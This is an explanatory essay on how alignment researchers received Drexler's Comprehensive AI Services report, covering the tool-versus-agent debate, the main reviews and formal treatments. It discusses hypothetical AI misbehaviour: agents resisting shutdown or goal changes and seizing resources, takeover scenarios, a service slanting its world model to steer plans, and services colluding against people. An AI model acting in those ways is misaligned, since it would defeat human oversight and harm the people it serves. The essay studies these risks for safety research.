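# How the alignment community received the Comprehensive AI Services report

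## What did the report propose, and what was it answering?

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which general ability belongs to a large and growing collection of AI services, so that no single machine has to possess it. K. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of about 210 pages from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford. A service, in this vocabulary, is an AI system that performs a task for a client and delivers bounded results, using bounded resources in bounded time. The client may be a person or another program. (The Center for AI Safety, an unrelated organisation, shares the initials.)

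Drexler wrote largely in response to people working on AI safety, and he argued against their common assumption that a sufficiently capable AI would be a unified agent, meaning one general-purpose system pursuing long-term goals in the world.

### The single superintelligent agent

The expectation goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and Nick Bostrom, at the Future of Humanity Institute, developed this argument into a detailed account of how such an explosion could go wrong.

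Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, summarised the institute's version from outside. In this version, somebody may build a machine vastly more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years. The machine will probably have a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, and will act to maximise that score. It will be powerful enough to reshape the world, and nobody will be able to stop it. Humans value only a tiny subset of what is possible, so a utility function written without great care would lead to disaster.

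In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) offered two theses to explain why a machine with a harmless goal could be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about calculating digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will still want many of the same things as means to those goals. The pi machine would calculate no more digits if its owners switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It would calculate fewer if they rewrote its goal, so it has a reason to prevent that. It could calculate more with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them. None of these reasons depends on malice or a survival instinct. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, making the same point with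 chess in about 1990. In Minsky's example, a machine that wanted only to play the best possible game could serve that goal by converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery.

Bostrom's reasoning holds only if the agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future, since otherwise it gains nothing by surviving. Much of Drexler's case depends on that condition.

### An earlier attempt: tool AI

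Before Drexler, Holden Karnofsky had questioned whether advanced AI had to be an agent. In a post of 11 May 2012, he explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. One of his main objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to follow it. As Karnofsky described them, both kinds of system calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but an agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows the user the calculation. He thought that a very intelligent tool would have no motive to deceive anyone, and that tools ought to be the default picture of advanced AI because practically all existing software already worked this way.

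Yudkowsky had replied by September, arguing that "show people the plan" was harder to program than to say. The program would have to model the user, predict what the user would come to believe, and choose its explanations accordingly, and each step could go wrong in the ways that worried the institute about agents. Users also could not always check the advice. If the system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, nobody could confirm by reading it that the protein would fold as promised. Yudkowsky added that most software acts without waiting for approval, including a car's stability control and programs that trade shares in microseconds. Yudkowsky allowed that tool AI might turn out to be the best design, but denied that this was obvious or that it would avoid the hard technical work.

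In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) dropped the guess that experts ignored AI risk because they had the tool-agent distinction in mind. Karnofsky's longer personal write-up, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, added a technical reason for doubting tools. It suggested that effective agents might be much easier to build than effective tools with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, and that deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but also a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

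From December 2016 to November 2018, Drexler shared a series of Google Docs with people in the field. They circulated widely but semi-privately, so the first summaries cited them as correspondence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), citing a private communication from 2017, gave a paragraph under "Alternate Views" to Drexler's view that a research process in which AI tools do more and more of the AI development could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent. The next paragraph reported that Bostrom and the essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, feared that the incentive to give tools more general powers would be too strong. Everitt and colleagues added that a system of specialised tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if none of its parts had them. The thesis and two of the main doubts about it were therefore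 in print by May 2018, seven months before the report came out.

*Reframing superintelligence* was published on 1 January 2019, according to the University of Oxford's catalogue. It has forty loosely connected sections, many of which repeat one another. In the preface, Drexler apologises for terminology that shifts between sections and for making little effort to credit earlier authors.

### From research tasks to general ability

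Drexler (2019) gave the shortest version of the argument as questions and answers on a slide in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a talk at a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January. Drexler argued that AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks. AI automates tasks, so it will eventually automate AI development as well. Automated development keeps improving the technology it runs on, and in the end it can supply whatever service people ask for.

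The report first argues that if AI will eventually be able to do every human task, it will be able to do AI research, because the tasks of AI research are human tasks. Drexler could point to software that researchers already had by 2017, which searched for better neural-network designs, training rules and settings. People still had to define the search space, and Drexler expected that to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

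Drexler then argues that AI research can speed itself up without any one program rewriting itself. Designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and laying out chips are separate, loosely connected jobs, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Progress in one speeds up the others, so the feedback that Good described can run through a whole field of research, as it already does among human researchers. Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement. A self-improving agent would have to combine all these functions in one system, which would make it harder to build, and Drexler sees no benefit that would justify the extra difficulty.

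The report also argues from timing. In the usual takeover story, a system becomes good at building AI before it becomes good at modelling the world and seizing power. At that point, its developers would have more immediate uses for it in their ordinary AI development, where they can inspect and test its output, than in sealing it up to improve itself. The argument is as much about incentives as engineering, and it depends on separate components performing roughly as well as one system trained to do everything. Drexler's evidence for that was the engineering practice of the time.

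Suppose a client wants something no existing AI service provides. Some services interpret the request and ask for clarification. Others propose designs, then build, test, monitor and upgrade the new system. Another, trained on news, fiction, law and advice columns, predicts what people would approve or disapprove of and flags proposals likely to cause trouble. Each service has a limited job, and so does whatever coordinates them. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. The collection meets that definition if it can develop a service for any task, even if no single service meets it.

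The proposal rests on a distinction between learning and competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, but the two are hard to separate in people. Drexler asks the reader to imagine an expert whom a drug has left unable to form new long-term memories. The expert could still solve hard problems, and we would still call that intelligence. Software routinely separates learning from performance. Self-driving cars send their driving data to a central developer, which trains and tests an improved version and sends it to the whole fleet, so the cars need not learn anything on the road. A system that does not change while it works is easier to test than one that modifies itself.

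### What a translator wants

Drexler's favourite example is language translation. To translate superbly, a system would need to know a great deal about the world, including psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of those. In principle its knowledge could be superhuman. But its task ends with the last sentence of the output, so getting more computers next year or staying switched on after the job would not help it do the task.

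This argument draws on Bostrom's own premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, a highly intelligent system can have a small, bounded goal, for which pursuing the convergent subgoals would waste effort. Drexler adds that optimisation, which alignment researchers tended to treat as a source of danger, favours safety here. He writes that the components of a system trained for both quality and low cost "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination", because developers will remove whatever does not help with the task.

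The translation example shows that broad knowledge and long-term goals are separable. But translation is about the easiest case, since it happens in one pass and affects the world only through its text. Running a company or planning a military campaign looks different. Drexler answers that larger undertakings break down into pieces, such as consulting the client, proposing options, supplying resources and checking results, and that each piece has a natural end. That is plausible for a good deal of engineering, but Drexler claims it for "essentially all practical tasks", with less support. One supporting prediction has aged badly. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because unneeded abilities use up resources. Large language models, which translate as one skill among many, do not fit that expectation, and Drexler updated the report's model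 in light of them in 2023.

Drexler also tries to rebut an argument from decision theory that any rational system, or any group of them, amounts to a single agent maximising one utility function. The argument rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that if an agent's choices meet certain conditions of consistency, they maximise the expected value (the sum of each outcome's score multiplied by its probability) of some utility function. But these conditions are easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, as does one that is indifferent between all outcomes, or one that acts only once, since it takes more than one choice to be inconsistent. A translation system that works as a fixed function also meets them, without having any plans for the world.

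A group of rational agents need not act as a single agent. There is no standard way to add up their utilities, and game theory shows that they can settle on one outcome even when another would leave some of them better off and none worse off. Drexler regards this as useful. If one service proposes plans and a rival looks for flaws in them, the client benefits because the two do not act as one. The argument shows that services do not logically have to merge into a single maximiser, but Drexler leaves open whether a particular large collection of them would come to behave like an agent in practice.

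### "C" for "G"

Drexler told the workshop that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". In the safety debates of the time, people often used AGI (artificial general intelligence) as though general ability and a general agent were the same thing. Comprehensive services would cover every task, including creating services for new tasks, so they would provide general ability without requiring a general agent. Drexler therefore argues in the report that anyone who claims an AGI agent could provide something beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the model or is rejecting it as infeasible or incoherent.

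Part of this is true by definition, because a comprehensive set of services includes every service. That can make the model look harder to refute than it is. Critics can still dispute whether people will ever assemble such a set, how well it would work compared with a single agent, and whether it would remain a set of bounded services.

The slides call the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". In Drexler's description, AI already develops through research and reaches users as services, and this pattern can continue all the way to superhuman ability. He also advises developers to keep to the pattern deliberately, because it gives them separate parts to test, competing systems to compare, and stable products to inspect. Drexler considers the match fortunate, since developers will adopt safety advice more readily when it fits what they already do. If companies turned out to prefer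 unified agents, the description would be wrong, and the advice might still be good but would be harder to put into practice. Drexler does not claim that the forecast is certain, and asks only that models of this kind receive "substantial and arguably predominant weight" in thinking about AI safety.

### What Drexler concedes

Drexler accepts in the report that unified agents are possible. Services able to build any AI system could also build a dangerous agent, and would make that easier than it is now. Because so many people want to create AGI, Drexler thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it. The hope is that by then the world will already have highly capable services, some of them devoted to security, and will not face the agent unprepared. Drexler also says that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that coupled services might develop agent-like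 behaviour nobody intended. He therefore recommends continuing research on agents, partly to identify which combinations of components are hazardous.

Drexler also considers misuse. He imagines somebody giving a system trained by reinforcement learning full access to the internet, with the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system might bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news, or crash a power grid, to bring the price down. AI could also do harm without a malicious user. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people and keeping conversations going as long as possible, and he expects AI to become very good at pleasing the people it harms. In the preface, he argues that what advanced AI systems might choose to do is a relatively tractable problem, and that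 the harder questions concern what people will choose to do with them.

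## How did early readers and surveys present it?

The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Comprehensive AI Services*, lists six people who had written about the report by May 2020. Those who tried to explain the whole model agreed that its central claim was that a collection of bounded services could supply general ability before anyone builds a unified agent. They differed on how much AI research would run without people and whether Drexler was making a forecast or a recommendation.

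Some early readers had known the ideas for a while. Drexler had circulated drafts and spoken at EA Global London in 2018, where he said that Minsky had urged him to write up their conversations from about 1990 and that he had only just got round to it.

### Shah's summary

Rohin Shah posted the first summary on 8 January 2019, a week after the report came out. Shah was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment research. The summary appeared on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's informal discussion. It focuses on the earlier chapters, which Shah thought more important for understanding the core model, and covers little of the later chapters on strategy and the details of how AI might develop.

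Shah kept Drexler's argument from research tasks to general ability, and his definition of a service as bounded in its results, resources and time. Some systems trained by reinforcement learning meet that definition, as long as they work in episodes with a fixed end. Shah also discussed at length a safety argument about communication. Services in Drexler's model exchange information through clearly defined channels. A single service may be as opaque inside as any neural network, but engineers can inspect what goes into it and infer what information it could have. They can also supply a capability from outside during training so that the service does not develop it itself.

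Shah read Drexler as saying that applications might have to wait for human approval, but basic AI research could keep improving without a person in the loop, so an intelligence explosion could happen before anyone built an agent. In bracketed comments marked as personal opinion, Shah objected that Drexler had not engaged with the worry about systems that learn or plan while in use, and that a single system would eventually outperform the services at most tasks.

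Shah had read the report three or four times by then, and later explained that this was because it was hard to understand. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, was puzzled by part of the argument and asked Shah, "Do you get it?" Shah doubted ever being able to say yes with confidence. Other sympathetic readers have had the same trouble. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a later essay by someone who had followed and loved Drexler's writing for more than a decade, calls it "tricky or frustrating" and advises readers to work out the implications and objections for themselves.

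Shah explained that the report's early chapters give Drexler's own model, while many of the later ones answer particular objections or draw out implications. On this reading, Drexler discussed at length how to defend the world against AGI agents because Shah and others had kept telling him that agents would be much more capable than services, not because he expected this himself.

After the summary appeared, Shah and Drexler exchanged emails, and Shah posted extracts with permission. Shah reduced their disagreement to two questions: whether advanced systems will be modular and transparent or opaque and tightly integrated, and whether integrated systems, if they prevail, will have long-term goals. On the first, Shah expected services to come first for any given task and integrated systems to replace them gradually as computing power, data and model size grew. Drexler replied that agents only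 look simpler and more efficient because people imagine their machinery hidden in a box. On the second question Shah was closer to Drexler, and thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks. Shah still worried about "inner optimizers", systems that come out of training with a search process, and perhaps a goal, of their own. A reader can therefore reject Drexler's prediction about modularity and still accept much of what he says about goals, though the later debate often conflates the two.

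The focus on the early chapters left out an argument in chapter 40, which one commenter drew attention to. Drexler argues there that existing supercomputers probably have more raw processing power than a human brain. Another commenter, Hoagy, worked through one of his examples. Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, needs about 10⁹ arithmetic operations a second, so a machine that performs 10¹⁵ a second could run a million copies. Drexler estimates that comparable speech recognition occupies about a thousandth of the human brain, so a whole brain would be equivalent to about a thousand copies. By this estimate, the machine has a thousand times the brain's capacity. Drexler made similar estimates for other tasks and concluded that the ratio was about ten or more. Adrià Garriga-alonso added that the comparison covers running a trained network, which takes little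 compute, and leaves out training it, which takes a lot. Drexler admits that the fraction of the brain a task occupies is a guess. But if he is even roughly right, the first software with broad abilities will arrive when hardware already has more processing power than it needs. Readers of Shah's summary would not have learned that Drexler thought this.

Wei Dai complained that the report gave too little space to "human safety problems", meaning weaknesses in people's own values and judgement that AI could make worse, for instance by changing their circumstances too quickly. Wei Dai had read a draft and written three posts on these problems partly in response, without citing it because Drexler apparently did not want its existence publicly known. Drexler had replied that two of the problems were "critically important", yet Wei Dai counted only three short paragraphs on them in the finished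 report. Wei Dai also disliked Drexler's framing of the remaining danger as a matter of what people choose to do with their capabilities, and preferred to ask how to design systems of humans and AI together to minimise the total risk. Shah thought additional services might help, for example by estimating how disruptive a new technology would be, but had no detailed idea of how to build them.

LessWrong's editors curated Shah's summary, promoting it to readers as one of the site's better posts. In the curation notice, Oliver Habryka called the report one of the most interesting things written on AI alignment in the past year, and Shah's post the best summary and commentary available. He also disagreed with large parts of the report and said he was less able than a working researcher to judge its usefulness. The curation is therefore good evidence that people found the report interesting, but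 no evidence that they agreed with it.

Later comments on the page follow the same pattern. One reader wrote that Drexler had made concrete some intuitions many people already relied on, and that the discussion had moved forward even though those intuitions were not very good at modelling AGI. The same reader credited the exchange between Wei Dai and Shah with making the ideas understandable. Another was mainly grateful for a perspective far from the usual ones. In the review of 2019 posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, its sister site for alignment researchers, Shah's summary received two nominations, according to the Forum's *Nominated Posts for the 2019 Review*. Two was the minimum needed to advance, and most posts on the list received exactly two, including some that became much better known.

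A commenter under Shah's summary believed the Future of Humanity Institute planned to publish the report, perhaps in edited form, as a book like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The University of Oxford's archive lists Drexler's work as a report.

### A forecast or a research agenda

Richard Ngo published a second account, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), four days after Shah's, which he had not read when he wrote his own. He had talked with Drexler several times over the preceding months and had read most of the report. He revised his summary after Drexler commented on early drafts, but warned that it probably still contained some misrepresentations.

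Ngo, unlike Shah, noted that Drexler came to AI from nanotechnology, where he had advocated "atomically precise manufacturing" in place of machines that copy themselves. Ngo saw the same approach in CAIS. In both cases, Drexler keeps the powerful technology but removes the single machine that reproduces or improves itself.

Ngo describes automated research in less dramatic terms than Shah does. In his account, services would help improve AI technology, "but usually with humans in the loop", much as scientists use science to build better tools for research. One can reconcile the two readings, since Drexler argued that human oversight is compatible with recursive technology improvement. But someone who read only Shah would expect an intelligence explosion, which Ngo's account hardly suggests.

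Ngo also wrote that, under this model, safety researchers should study which combinations of designs, tasks and selection pressures might make a system of services behave dangerously, and how to specify a bounded task properly. They should expect to keep advising developers and correcting course as services improve. The older picture had encouraged them to think of safety as a problem that somebody must solve once, before switching on the first superintelligent agent.

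Ngo was broadly sympathetic to Drexler's claim that AI services might well replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs significantly before anyone built a single system that could do everything. Ngo imagined a system that learns from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as a lawyer does. If this happened in many professions, society would change enormously before AI became dangerous in the adversarial way that alignment researchers usually discuss.

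Ngo thought CAIS might describe the early steps towards AGI well but the most worrying period badly. Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with an agent. Drexler got credit for making people say which tasks they expect AGI to do, but Ngo worried that Drexler had replaced one fuzzy concept, AGI, with another, "service", which makes sense for current technology but may not for much more powerful systems. Ngo therefore valued CAIS most as a research agenda for finding out how AI systems made of modular, bounded parts behave, and whether they are safer or more dangerous than the alternatives.

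That verdict separates the model's usefulness from its truth, whereas Drexler had offered the model as both a description and a recommendation. Readers of Shah's summary made a similar distinction. ryan_b argued that CAIS was worth promoting even if agents would eventually win out, because research money and doctoral students devoted to bounded services would not be devoted to unbounded agents. Shah replied that expecting agents to outperform services was no argument against pursuing services, but called the strategic question hard and took no strong view. Shah told another commenter that CAIS was "not really an approach to AI safety", and was mostly a different prediction of how people will reach superintelligence.

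To Shah, CAIS seemed more likely than any other single scenario, such as emulating human brains on computers, because it extends existing trends while the others need something qualitatively new. Shah thought it was probably not more likely than all the other scenarios combined. The prediction would be undermined, Shah added, if researchers discovered one general learning algorithm that worked for everything. Services would then no longer be a step toward AGI agents, and somebody would build an agent for the economic benefits that services had not yet captured.

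Peter McCluskey's review appeared on the Bayesian Investor Blog on 30 January, according to the EA Forum. McCluskey also commented under Shah's summary, covering two matters in more detail than the summary does. One is the meaning of "bounded", which McCluskey explained as a limit on which parts of space and time a system's objective covers. The objective of a trained image-recognition network, for example, covers at most the numbers it is about to output, and not what happens in the world afterwards.

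The other is strategic planning, which Drexler discusses in chapter 27. Shah's summary had said only that people could keep making the important strategic decisions, with help from services. On rereading the chapter, McCluskey concluded that Drexler expects senior decision makers to use a planning service powerful enough to produce plans with dangerously broad goals, and to restrict other people's access to it. McCluskey suspected Drexler of being deliberately vague about what safeguards such a service would contain. This plan also requires relatively responsible organisations to develop CAIS well before anybody else has equally powerful AI. McCluskey found that plausible, but thought it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

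The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the report two weeks later, on 14 February, with a question about how lumpy AI services would be.

### Alexander and Baumann

Scott Alexander presented the model to the general readers of the blog Slate Star Codex on 27 August. Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) describes Drexler as asking what would happen if future AI were like current AI, only better. Its main comparison is with physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, whereas engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun. Alexander suggested that evolution similarly had to fit writing, inventing and planning into one mind with its own drives, and that engineers need not do the same. A service that ran presidential campaigns could not design a rocket, just as Photoshop cannot run a spreadsheet.

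Alexander's account is the easiest of the early ones to follow, but it leaves out the mechanism that was supposed to make the services comprehensive. Alexander wrote that superintelligent services "would not self-improve", and that human researchers would still have to apply the insights of AI research services and build things with them. He thought automating every part of AI research might be possible in theory, but would be an odd project that nobody would choose first. Drexler does deny that a single service would rewrite itself, but the report relies on recursive technology improvement to reach superhuman ability across all tasks. The campaign example has also dated, in the same way as Drexler's prediction about translation systems.

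Alexander paid more attention to misuse than Shah or Ngo did. He connected it with a worry of Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that AI may be better at tasks with a measurable target, such as increasing clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving a website's users something of real value. If so, AI would strengthen some of the worst tendencies in society more than it would help people resist them. Alexander noted that Drexler does not discuss this, but thought it was in the spirit of Drexler's concerns.

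Alexander still had three doubts about the central dispute. First, some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need common sense. Drexler thinks a system with broad knowledge and the ability to learn on the fly can do them and still be a service, but Alexander was unsure. Second, Alexander wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, since training a system in a simulated world resembles the evolution that produced human drives. Third, people and animals decide what to look at, what to read and whom to ask, and systems that direct their own thinking this way might one day outperform those that do not.

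Alexander thought Drexler had shown how different Bostrom's agent was from the AI of the time. To make paperclips, a 2019 system would need large amounts of data on earlier attempts. It would learn what had worked, suggest some plans to a person, and perhaps make production 10% more effective. But Alexander thought the weakness of such a system was itself a reason someone would eventually build the agent, and did not understand why Drexler disagreed. People who read the review before publication disagreed with Drexler more strongly. They still thought that Bostrom was right and that agents were more likely than services, and many referred Alexander to Gwern's essay on tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky.

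Alexander came to no firm conclusion, but was worried about not having thought of the idea while reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, since it now looked like common sense. Alexander calls this "a mistake of creativity". Readers replied that the parts had been available for years, in Hanson's writing about an economy of many AI systems and in the debate over tool AI, and Alexander agreed that combining the two more or less gives Drexler's thesis. Alexander also reports that Drexler had said in conversation a few years earlier that his work was getting a mixed reception. That was before publication, so the remark describes how people received the drafts.

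The last of these accounts to appear was the first to be written. The EA Forum dates *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* to 21 May 2020 and describes it as a summary of the 2019 report. But Tobias Baumann, who writes about how to reduce future suffering, notes at the top that he wrote it in 2017 and that it may not match Drexler's latest version, so it shows what one reader took from the drafts.

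Baumann's bullet points cover material that the better-known summaries had shortened or left out, including Drexler's argument that several superintelligent systems could check one another without colluding against people. They also include his distinction between a system that learns from rewards and the finished product of that learning, which need not seek rewards, and a comparison of evolved and engineered systems. Animals learn from their own experience and pass on knowledge by teaching and imitation, while AI systems can learn from data pooled across many machines, and engineers copy code. Continuing to exist and acting on the world in its own interest are necessary for an evolved creature but optional for an engineered system. This comparison explains, better than anything in the other summaries, why Drexler thought the usual picture of AI contained unstated assumptions from biology.

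Baumann thought the ideas had some merit and liked that Drexler questioned key assumptions, but argued for much more uncertainty about the future of AI than Drexler's writing implied. Baumann was also "fairly sceptical" of Drexler's claim that competition would not force people to hand high-level strategy to machines. Drexler's reasons were that such decisions are less urgent than most and that people could choose among excellent options suggested by AI systems.

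### Surveys of the field

*AGI Safety Research Agendas*, Shah's slides for a 2019 workshop, divides research on AGI safety into five parts: understanding AGI, limiting it, making it robust, making it helpful, and making it interpretable. CAIS is in the first part, under the question "What even is going on with AGI?" The only other entry there is embedded agency, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute programme that studies agents who are part of the world they reason about. Both CAIS and embedded agency begin by rejecting a common simplification, and neither is a technique for making a given system safe, although embedded agency is a theory of agents and CAIS is an attempt to do without them.

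Shah covered the same topics at length in an interview with Lucas Perry, the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* (2019). He discussed CAIS last and introduced it as a forecast with some advice attached. Shah explained that by an "AGI agent" Drexler meant a system that pursues long-term goals, is fully integrated, and can be treated as a black box. An AI without all three features would not be quite what Drexler was arguing against.

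Perry asked whether the collection of services might develop goals that none of its parts had. Shah agreed that it might and said Drexler listed this as a research problem. But Shah argued that a world of services would offer checks that a single agent would not. If the service that ran a paperclip company began to consult a synthetic biology service, somebody could notice and ask why. Perry wondered whether engineers could build the same checkpoints into an agent. Shah thought they could not, at least with systems trained as one piece, because engineers might know where information flows inside such a system and still be unable to read it.

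As in the written summary, Shah expected services to come first and agents to follow, because agents would be more expensive and take longer to develop. Drexler, as Shah understood him, thought the world might stay with services indefinitely. Shah also warned against treating the choice as CAIS or no CAIS, since there were many possible scenarios and reality would probably be a mixture. Later in the conversation, Shah gave several reasons for being more optimistic than much of the field. One was that systems that maximise something over the long term seemed less likely to Shah than to many colleagues.

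Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which links to more than 300 articles, places CAIS under "Basic analysis of AI risk", straight after the argument that powerful AI will pursue goals, as a challenge to that argument. The January 2019 summary had emphasised automated research as the source of general ability, whereas the review begins with the benefits of specialisation, for AI as for people. Shah's example is having specialised in AI research instead of plumbing. The review adds that CAIS allows for systems that can learn in many domains, but that they would specialise for efficiency and so become competent in only a few. Shah also reports the objection that integrated systems would eventually outcompete separate services, and a reply that separate services can also coordinate. The review says that CAIS makes the traditional risks less likely than people had thought, but that other risks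 emerging from the whole system may be greater, a more mixed conclusion than that of some readers who had found CAIS reassuring.

The EA Forum entry has yet another emphasis, defining CAIS as an approach to understanding superintelligence in which agency is one optional capability among many that services could have. In a January 2022 revision of the entry, the newest reading listed is Baumann's summary from May 2020.

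### The model as a diagram

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), a paper by four DeepMind researchers, gives CAIS its most formal treatment. It draws the main proposals for safe AGI in a single notation so that readers can compare their assumptions. CAIS comes last, in the half of the paper about systems that answer questions, after proposals such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

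A causal influence diagram consists of nodes and arrows. A square node is a decision, and a diamond is a score that the decision-maker tries to maximize. The other nodes are facts about the world. A solid arrow means that one thing influences another. A dotted arrow into a square means that the decision-maker knows that fact when deciding.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees the state of the world, S₁, and chooses an action, A₁. Together, these influence the next state, S₂, where the agent chooses again. Each state brings a reward, and the agent tries to maximise the total, R₁ + R₂ + R₃ and so on. Since A₁ influences S₂, and through it S₃, the agent has a reason to consider later rewards when choosing A₁, and over enough steps this leads to long-term planning.

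Everitt and colleagues draw CAIS as a diagram in which each service has its own colour, decisions and score. For example, one service might model the world by choosing a description of it, aiming to do well on its own score. An arrow carries this description to a second service, which uses it to choose a plan, aiming to do well on a different score. A third service might use the plan to make a decision. Each service pursues a short-term goal with limited resources, and the scores are never added into a total that some larger agent maximises.

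The notation also helps to identify problematic incentives. A system has an incentive to influence something if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its own score. In the paper's example, a program that predicts share prices forecasts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If investors trust the program, the company may go bankrupt, which makes the prediction correct and earns the program full marks.

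The same test applies to services. If developers score the world-modelling service against independently collected data, nothing the planner does can affect its score. If they score it by how well the resulting plans turn out, a path runs from its output through the planner to its score, and the service has an incentive to slant its description of the world to steer the plans. Keeping tasks short would not by itself prevent this. Drexler's argument about bounded goals therefore depends on developers choosing carefully what to reward, which the diagram shows more clearly than his prose.

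The diagram is an incomplete picture of the model. Everitt and colleagues mention that CAIS also allows services to develop and train other services, but their simple version leaves this out, although recursive technology improvement depends on it. They also say that Drexler sees the main danger in large collections of services, whereas his preface says the harder questions are about what people will choose to do with AI. In the diagram's notation, a system counts as an agent whenever treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. This works for each service separately, but Everitt and colleagues concede that the system as a whole "does not naturally fit into this view".

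## Would unified agents outperform a system of services?

Few of Drexler's critics denied that a collection of services could, in principle, do whatever a unified agent could. They doubted that it would do so as well, as fast or as cheaply. If an agent were clearly better, they argued, somebody would build one, and services would only be a stage on the way. Most of their arguments concern Shah's question of whether advanced systems will be modular or integrated, but they can easily be mistaken for answers to his separate question about long-term goals.

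Drexler argues that people value AI for the jobs it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or disarming an opponent, and that no single job needs every ability an AI could have. He expects some researchers to build human-like agents anyway, out of curiosity and long-standing ambition. But he thinks armies and companies, which compete on results, have no reason to prefer an agent unless its results are better or easier to get.

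### End-to-end training

Shah expected a unified agent to outperform a system of services, because of the history of deep learning. Computer vision researchers once designed image features by hand and then trained a classifier on them. Networks that learned everything from the raw pixels to the final label later outperformed those systems. The same thing happened in language processing, and in early 2019 Shah thought it was happening in robotics. He concluded that end-to-end training, in which one model learns a whole task, generally works better than joining separately designed parts. He expected structured systems to come first because they need less computing power.

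In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo gave a reason the lesson might hold generally. Engineers who divide a system into parts have to decide what each part does and what passes between the parts, and Ngo argued that people do not understand thinking well enough to make those decisions well. Training can find a division that nobody would have thought of, or that nobody can describe.

Drexler gave this objection its own section in the report. He agreed that end-to-end training had produced "startling advances" and that it tends to produce black boxes. He conceded that if it also proved an efficient way to build systems with extremely broad abilities, engineers might no longer be able to pick out individual parts to train and test. But he doubted that anyone could sensibly train a truly general system this way, because it has no single end to train for. Someone would have to choose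 the inputs, outputs and objectives for a system meant to converse, drive a car and do AI research. At the time, researchers were struggling to transfer learning even between similar video games. Drexler therefore expected developers to train each competence in depth and combine the results.

His example is a child running after a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. A car that learned only from driving would know little about this behaviour, so its designers should give it a separate model of human behaviour trained on many settings. But the example supports broad training at least as much as it supports separate parts, because one network trained on both roads and playgrounds would also have seen the child. Within a few years, developers were building large language models on much the same principle, which led Drexler to reassess his model in 2023. The difficulty of transferring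 what a system has learned has held up worst of all his reasons for expecting structure.

Some designs also fall between separate services and a unified agent. One commenter on Shah's summary imagined a language service that supplies its representation of a text to several others, including a translator and a program that corrects typing. When the translator makes a mistake, training could adjust both the translator and the language service. Engineers would still see separate services, but they would be training part of the network as one system. Shah broadly agreed, and thought the main drawback would be that the shared representation would become increasingly specialised to the services using it and harder for people to interpret. Drexler allows for something similar when he writes that components can be distinct and yet "deeply integrated". A system of services trained this way might capture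 a good deal of the advantage of end-to-end training, but it would lose some of the readable communication that was supposed to make it safer.

### The machinery inside the agent

Drexler's more general answer, in his emails to Shah, was that the apparent advantage of agents is an "illusion of simplicity". In the report, he argues that an agent that improves itself without limit has to contain the equivalent of a fully automated AI research programme. An agent that can do any task has to contain the equivalent of all the services and whatever coordinates them, so calling either system an agent doesn't remove any of the work.

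He also objects that the comparison is uneven, because discussions of AGI agents typically assume some unexplained breakthrough in machine learning. Anyone who assumes this for agents should assume it for services too, which would remove the agents' head start.

McCluskey wondered whether the intuition favoring unified agents came partly from analogies with people. Comparing driven founders such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates with the post office may lead us to expect a unified agent to be more visionary than a collection of services. McCluskey distrusted this analogy but had nothing more rigorous to replace it with. McCluskey added that if the analogy was no help, the novelty of the situation was also a reason to distrust Drexler's extrapolation from ordinary software practice.

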